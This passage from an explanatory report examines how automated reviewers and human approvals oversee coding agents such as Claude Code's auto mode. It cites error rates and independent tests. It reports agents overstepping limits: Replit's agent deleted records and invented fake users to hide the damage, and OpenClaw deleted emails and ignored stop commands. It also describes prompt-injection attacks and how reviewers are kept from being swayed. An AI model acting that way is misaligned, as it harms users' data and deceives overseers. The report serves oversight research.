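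For the branches, two existing commands would be enough. `git fetch` updates the local record of what is on the server, and `git branch -r --no-merged origin/main` lists the branches with work that isn't in the main project. If `payments` is on that list, the person knows to ask before deleting it.

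## Automated reviewers and the decision to ask a person

Claude Code increasingly uses a model to decide whether each action may run. In March 2026 Anthropic described auto mode, which sends actions to an automated reviewer instead of showing the user a permission prompt. Soldani found that by November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while sessions launched with the command for running unattended still started in manual mode.

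### How auto mode decides

Claude Code first checks whether an action needs a review at all. Anthropic sorts actions into three groups:

| Kind of action | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that can't change anything, and actions covered by the user's narrow allow-rules | Searching the project's files | Runs at once |
| Edits to files inside the project folder | Rewriting a function | Runs at once, because the user can inspect the edit in Git later |
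| Everything else | Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services | Goes to the reviewer |

Auto mode ignores broad allow-rules, such as one that approves every Python command, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage skip the reviewer.

The review has two stages. In the first, a model answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run. If the first stage flags an action, the model gets the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. This second stage takes more time and compute, but it runs only on the few flagged actions, and its main purpose is to clear the harmless ones.

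The reviewer's instructions contain more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security and skipping checks on shared systems. A few exceptions allow actions such as installing packages that the project already lists. By default, the reviewer trusts only the repository the agent is working in, but a company can also name servers and accounts it trusts.

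Two further instructions matter most for judging blast radius. The reviewer has to consider what an action would really do, so if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the reviewer assesses the program. It also has to treat only what the user asked for as authorised. It should therefore block the branch deletion, which the user's vague request didn't cover.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, which in this case might be to list the branches and ask. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if nobody is there to ask.

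### What the reviewer receives

Claude Code shows the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's prose and the tools' output.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it can't sway the reviewer. An agent that mistook a colleague's branches for its own might write "these are definitely mine" before deleting them, and a reviewer that read this might accept it. Anthropic also removes the tool results, because hostile instructions usually arrive through them. If a web page contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address and the agent follows it, the reviewer can't be misled by the page because it never receives it, but it can still see that the user didn't ask for the upload. A separate program scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

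Anthropic also tried adding the agent's prose and the tool results to the reviewer's input. The reviewer then did worse on a test set of overreaching actions, perhaps because a long transcript is harder to read and includes the agent's own view of the situation. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

Because the reviewer doesn't receive tool results, it can't check where a value came from. In the "cancel my job" case, for instance, it can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it. In the branch deletion, it wouldn't receive a list showing who last worked on `payments`, even if the agent had just fetched it.

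In August, Anthropic announced checks on a repository's status and a push's destination, which fill part of this gap. Claude Code supplies these facts itself, so the agent can't slant them. The same approach could work for branches, but someone would have to write the lookup.

### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic published its first error rates in March 2026. The 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 overreaching actions in the table come from Anthropic employees' sessions. Employees had refused the overreaching actions, or someone had flagged them afterwards. The 1,000 data leaks are synthetic.

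| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to about 40, but it lets through more dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

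In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user's consent covered an action that could do so much damage. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a forced push, which can overwrite saved history. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

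This is hard for any reviewer, because the answer may depend on something the user was thinking but never wrote down. A user who reads the prompt knows what they meant, and that is their one clear advantage over the software.

In August, Anthropic made some decisions independent of consent. Anthropic now has the reviewer refuse to send code or secrets to outside parties even if the user asks for it, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks before and after a round of improvements. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved version caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

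Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether text that an agent reads could redirect it into harmful actions. The test ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but this shows little about auto mode because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks bypassed. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about the effect of an automatic reviewer. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex.

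The graded sessions from real use, described earlier, also favour auto mode, although the users had chosen their own mode.

### Independent tests

Researchers outside Anthropic have found much higher error rates, on tasks they chose to be difficult.

For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for work on servers and deployments. Each made the user's goal clear but left open which things to act on, how far the damage could spread or how risky the work was. They judged 253 actions that changed something. The study took place in April, before the August improvements.

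Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured how many unnecessary actions a safety system would allow. They took 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated jobs in areas such as banking. In one, a landlord's notice raises the rent, and the agent has to change a standing payment to 1,200. The researchers also offered each system calls that the task didn't need, such as changing the payment to 0.01 or redirecting a different payment to a stranger. They calculated:

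leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of unneeded calls offered

The weights run from 1 for reading the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. When a system is offered one call of each kind, its leakage is 1/28 (about 4%) if it allows only the read and 27/28 (about 96%) if it allows only the irreversible action.

The third test concerns damage that the command doesn't reveal. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a routine tool also deleted or overwrote an important file. They paired each task with another that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

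| Test of auto mode | Harm that got through | Legitimate actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests | 81.0% of unauthorised actions, or 70.3% of those the reviewer examined | 31.9% |
| Sharma and colleagues, unneeded calls | 30%, weighted by severity | 1.3% to 2.5% |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues, hidden damage | 62.7% of dangerous tasks | 3.9% of harmless twins |

Auto mode did worst on the vague requests, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which it doesn't review. But among the 160 actions it did review, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so whether it blocked an action had almost no relation to whether the action was authorised. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload, which is fair because they deliberately tested the ambiguity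 that causes most of auto mode's known misses.

In the second test, four other systems had less leakage, between 8% and 13%, but they also refused 5% to 40% of the legitimate calls used to score auto mode. Auto mode seems to carry more risk in return for fewer interruptions. The comparison isn't exact because Sharma and colleagues could score auto mode only on calls that the agent attempted.

Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode's reviewer on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so their figures may not match those for Anthropic's product. Still, no reviewer could have told the dangerous tasks from their twins by the command alone. For example, programmers use `make clean && make` to delete old build files and rebuild a program, but what `clean` deletes depends on the project's settings and could be the source code.

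### Giving the reviewer the effects

The Caper system combines staged execution with an automated reviewer. It runs each shell command in a sealed container with the network switched off and records what the command did. The reviewer then gets a report of the effects, typically under one kilobyte. If the reviewer allows the command, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

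To see which information mattered, the researchers gave the same model different material:

| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without information about an action's effects, the reviewer treated everything as suspicious. With predicted effects, it prevented slightly more harm than with observed effects, but it still blocked most of the harmless counterparts. It could distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones only when it had the observed effects. In one task, a database update also dropped three tables. The report of its effects showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made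 a backup and ran only the part the user wanted.

On a separate collection of 682 tasks with more varied risks, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with Claude Code's auto mode and 10.0% when Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer. The rate with Caper was 6.7% in the simpler software the researchers used for most systems. Without a reviewer, the rate in that software was 19.7% with one agent model and 52.7% with another, so the choice of agent model affected the rate more than the choice of reviewer.

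The developers tested Caper themselves and ran each task only once. Caper has the same limitation as YoloFS, since it can undo only changes inside the container. For the branch deletion, its report would show an attempt to contact the server but not the colleague's lost work.

### Agents that recognise a risk but act anyway

There is evidence that having an agent review its own actions works badly, even when its model can recognise the danger.

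*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky in a simulation. For each case, the model first read a short description of what the agent did, such as deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they mattered, and said whether this was risky. It then judged the full record. Finally, it took over as the agent just before the risky step.

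| Test | Share of cases passed, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Recognise the risk in a short description | 98.5% to 99.7% |
| Recognise it in the full record | 60.4% to 88.4% |
| Act safely in the same situation | 4.9% to 25.6% |

The real gap between recognising a risk and acting safely is probably smaller than the measured one. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed the first two tests without recognising any risk. The last test was strict, because the agent passed only if another model gave its next steps the highest safety score. The researchers found no sign that more capable models closed the gap, but the newest models they tested were from early 2025.

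The proposed remedy is a second copy of the same model that reviews each action before it runs, using a short description of the situation that the model writes first. With this reviewer, the agents acted safely in 45% to 80% of cases, compared with 17% to 69% when their instructions included safety guidelines but no reviewer checked their actions. Their helpfulness scores stayed about the same.

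In one example, where an agent was about to share financial data, the reviewer objected to details such as the date range until it was given the short description, and then it detected that the agent was sending sensitive information without the user's consent. Models, like people, can apparently miss a more serious problem by focusing on the details of a command. But a description that a model writes from the full record can repeat the agent's mistaken assumptions. Anthropic tries to avoid this by removing the agent's prose.

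### Monitoring the whole sequence

A reviewer that judges one action at a time may miss a harmful combination of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company responded to this kind of problem. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that tests before release had not revealed. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training, gave users more visibility and control, and added monitoring of trajectories (the full sequences of an agent's actions). It then restored limited access.

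In the online shop example described earlier, the agent published customers' addresses through four permitted steps. Such a monitor could have tracked the addresses from one step to the next and raised an alarm before the agent published them.

Auto mode already does a little of this. Its reviewer receives the earlier tool calls, and the limit of three blocks in a row catches an agent that keeps trying for the same forbidden result. But the reviewer doesn't receive the tool results, so in the shop's case it wouldn't have the rows with the addresses. It might still infer the file's contents from the query.

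Sequence monitoring has its own timing problem. An alarm after the first step would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, since agents often have good reasons to read customer records, but waiting until the last step would be too late. The monitor also has to recognise which of many events matters to the user, which was difficult for the models that Sun and colleagues tested. Sequence monitoring therefore seems better as a supplement to reviewing single actions than as a replacement for it.

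### When a prompt is worth its cost

However good the reviewer is, a product still has to decide when to interrupt a person. A simple calculation helps. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, d the chance that the person catches the harm, and c the cost of the interruption. Then the expected cost is:

- without a prompt: p × L
- with a prompt: p × (1 − d) × L + c

The prompt is worthwhile if the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

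d × p × L > c

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001), the loss is $10,000, and an interruption costs $0.50, or about 30 seconds of work at $60 an hour. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers suggests that d is about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An early prompt is then worth 0.17 × 0.001 × $10,000 = $1.70, more than three times its cost. A late prompt is worth $0.50, the same as its cost.

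An automated reviewer lowers p, the chance that an action is harmful, for the actions it allows. If 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, a reviewer with Anthropic's March error rates would allow 17 harmful actions and about 99,500 harmless ones. The chance that an allowed action is harmful would therefore be about 0.00017, down from 0.001 before review.

| Situation | p | L | d | Value of a prompt |
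|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in a session, no reviewer | 0.001 | $10,000 | 17% | $1.70 |
| After 50 prompts, no reviewer | 0.001 | $10,000 | 5% | $0.50 |
| Early, after the reviewer allowed the action | 0.00017 | $10,000 | 17% | $0.29 |
| The same, but with a possible loss of $1 million | 0.00017 | $1,000,000 | 17% | $29 |

On these assumptions, asking about every action that the reviewer allows would waste people's time. Asking about actions that could cost a million dollars would be worthwhile even if the person is tired and catches only 5% of the harm. The size of the possible loss is therefore a better reason to interrupt someone than the type of command, but a product can use it only if it has some estimate of how much damage the action could do.

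In the same example, the reviewer would block 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. If Claude Code passed all of these to a person who caught 17% of the harmful ones, that person would approve about 69 of the 83. It is safer to keep the block and let the agent find another way, as auto mode does. The person might do much better with so few prompts to answer, especially if each came with the reviewer's reason, but nobody seems to have measured this.

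The formula also leaves out two drawbacks of asking a person. People sometimes refuse harmless actions, and every prompt makes them a little less attentive to the next one. A prompt that the formula barely justifies is therefore probably a bad idea.

### Automate the routine approvals

People disagree about which part of this calculation to improve. Some argue that software should handle routine decisions, leaving the rare, serious ones to people.

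The best argument for automated reviewers is the comparison with what people actually do. A reviewer that misses 17% of overreaching actions compares poorly with a careful expert, but Anthropic's testers missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands and did worse later in sessions. Many users also turn off approval prompts, so without an automated reviewer, often nobody would check the agent's actions before they run.

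Wang and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a user's request rarely contains enough information to settle whether an action is acceptable, and that a better model can't supply a fact that only the user knows. They also warn that an attack that misleads one model may mislead the model checking it. Auto mode reduces this second risk by withholding tool results from the checking model, but missing information remains a problem, as the results on vague requests show.

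They add that none of the 21 products they surveyed in April relied on a model alone to infer what the user wanted, and treat this as evidence from large-scale practice. That argument has weakened since Anthropic made auto mode the default, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Keep people active in the work

If software makes nearly all the decisions, the person may not be able to make the remaining ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise this problem as "oversight degrades the overseer" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

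Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation" in 1983. As a system takes over the routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. The operator is left with the rare, difficult cases, which need the most skill. A programmer who hasn't deleted a branch by hand for a year might then have to judge, in a few seconds, whether an agent's unusual deletion is safe.

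They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies can use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careful review even less likely. This is plausible, but they don't measure whether it happens.

Among other remedies, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users write down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or do some tasks without the agent to stay in practice. They also suggest that companies rotate people between tasks, avoid choosing overseers who benefit from a quick approval, and occasionally plant a known error to see whether the overseer catches it. Anthropic's study tested people this way, and a company could run a small version of it on its own staff.

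There is less direct evidence that oversight erodes skill than that people approve too much. Much of the evidence on skill comes from older automation or from people using chatbots for tasks such as writing essays. The decline in Anthropic's study happened within single sessions, so it probably reflects fatigue, which a break might relieve. Nobody has followed people who supervise agents for a year or two to see whether their judgement gets worse.

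Involving users in an agent's work does not guarantee good decisions. Pista's users understood more of the agent's work, but their spreadsheets were hardly better. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to dislike designs that make them think harder, and that measuring how carefully employees review can turn into workplace surveillance.

They do identify a gap in the cost calculation, which treats d as a fixed number. If people lose skill when they stop practising, a prompt that isn't worth showing today may still help someone make a better decision next month. But in that case, regular practice on realistic examples would probably be a better use of time than more prompts.

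### Limit what the agent can reach

The third position is to assume that every reviewer will sometimes be wrong, and to give the agent only the access the task requires. Security engineers call this restriction least privilege.

The main strength of a fixed rule is that it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement when the agent is about to act. Wang and colleagues compare two ways to stop an agent from reading private files. One is a rule such as "only read files in this project", which software can check exactly and almost instantly. The other is to have a model decide whether a particular file is relevant to fixing a bug, which it may get wrong.

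Written instructions aren't a substitute for such limits. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes an investor who gave Replit's coding agent important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of business executives and then invented 4,000 fake users to hide the damage. In another case, a researcher at Meta told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but not to act without her approval. It began deleting emails, ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone, and continued until she shut down the program. An agent with permission only to read her emails couldn't have deleted any.

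It is hard to work out in advance what a task needs. Sharma and colleagues show that tight limits can work in principle. A set of rules written from the tasks' known solutions allowed 91% of the necessary calls, with only 0.2% leakage. Real systems have to guess the rules without those solutions. With one such system, AC4A, agents completed 51% of tasks, down from 86%. Another, Progent, did not reduce task completion when the stronger of two models wrote its rules, but its leakage was about 10%.

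Limits also tend to loosen over time, because each click on "always allow" widens the agent's access. Wang and colleagues found only two products that helped users narrow it again. An agent can do harm even within its limits, as the shop's agent did with permissions it needed.

Even so, limits are the best place to start, because they reduce the damage from mistakes that both the software and the person miss. In the calculation, they lower L for every action at once. An automated reviewer lowers p, and support for people's attention and skill raises d. A company can do all three, since each changes a different term. The disagreement is mostly about where to put effort and how much risk to accept from the remaining actions.

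### What the law and official guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, so many ordinary coding agents probably fall outside this rule. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers under the Act should be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, override or disregard it, and intervene. They should also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

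Article 14, which requires human oversight, doesn't specify the level at which a person has to oversee the system. Huang distinguishes three levels: the task the user asks for, the individual operations the agent carries out, and the outcome, where the consequences show up. A company could record that someone approved 47 operations and still have no evidence that anyone agreed to their combined result.

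Singapore's 2026 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI includes more specific measures. Huang lists risk assessment before deployment, limits on the agent's permissions, human accountability, technical controls, testing and continuous monitoring. The framework still relies largely on identifying high-stakes actions or points for intervention in advance. That helps with a single action people can recognise as dangerous beforehand, such as deleting a production database, but less with a series of permitted steps that becomes harmful only in combination.

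Huang favours overseeing outcomes and points to a Google DeepMind proposal that people should give an agent a task only if software can verify the result. That would work for some programming tasks, though tests can miss defects, as the earlier experiment with silent defects showed. But it would rule out most everyday requests. For "clean up old branches", the user would first have to specify which branches should remain, which is the difficult part of the task.
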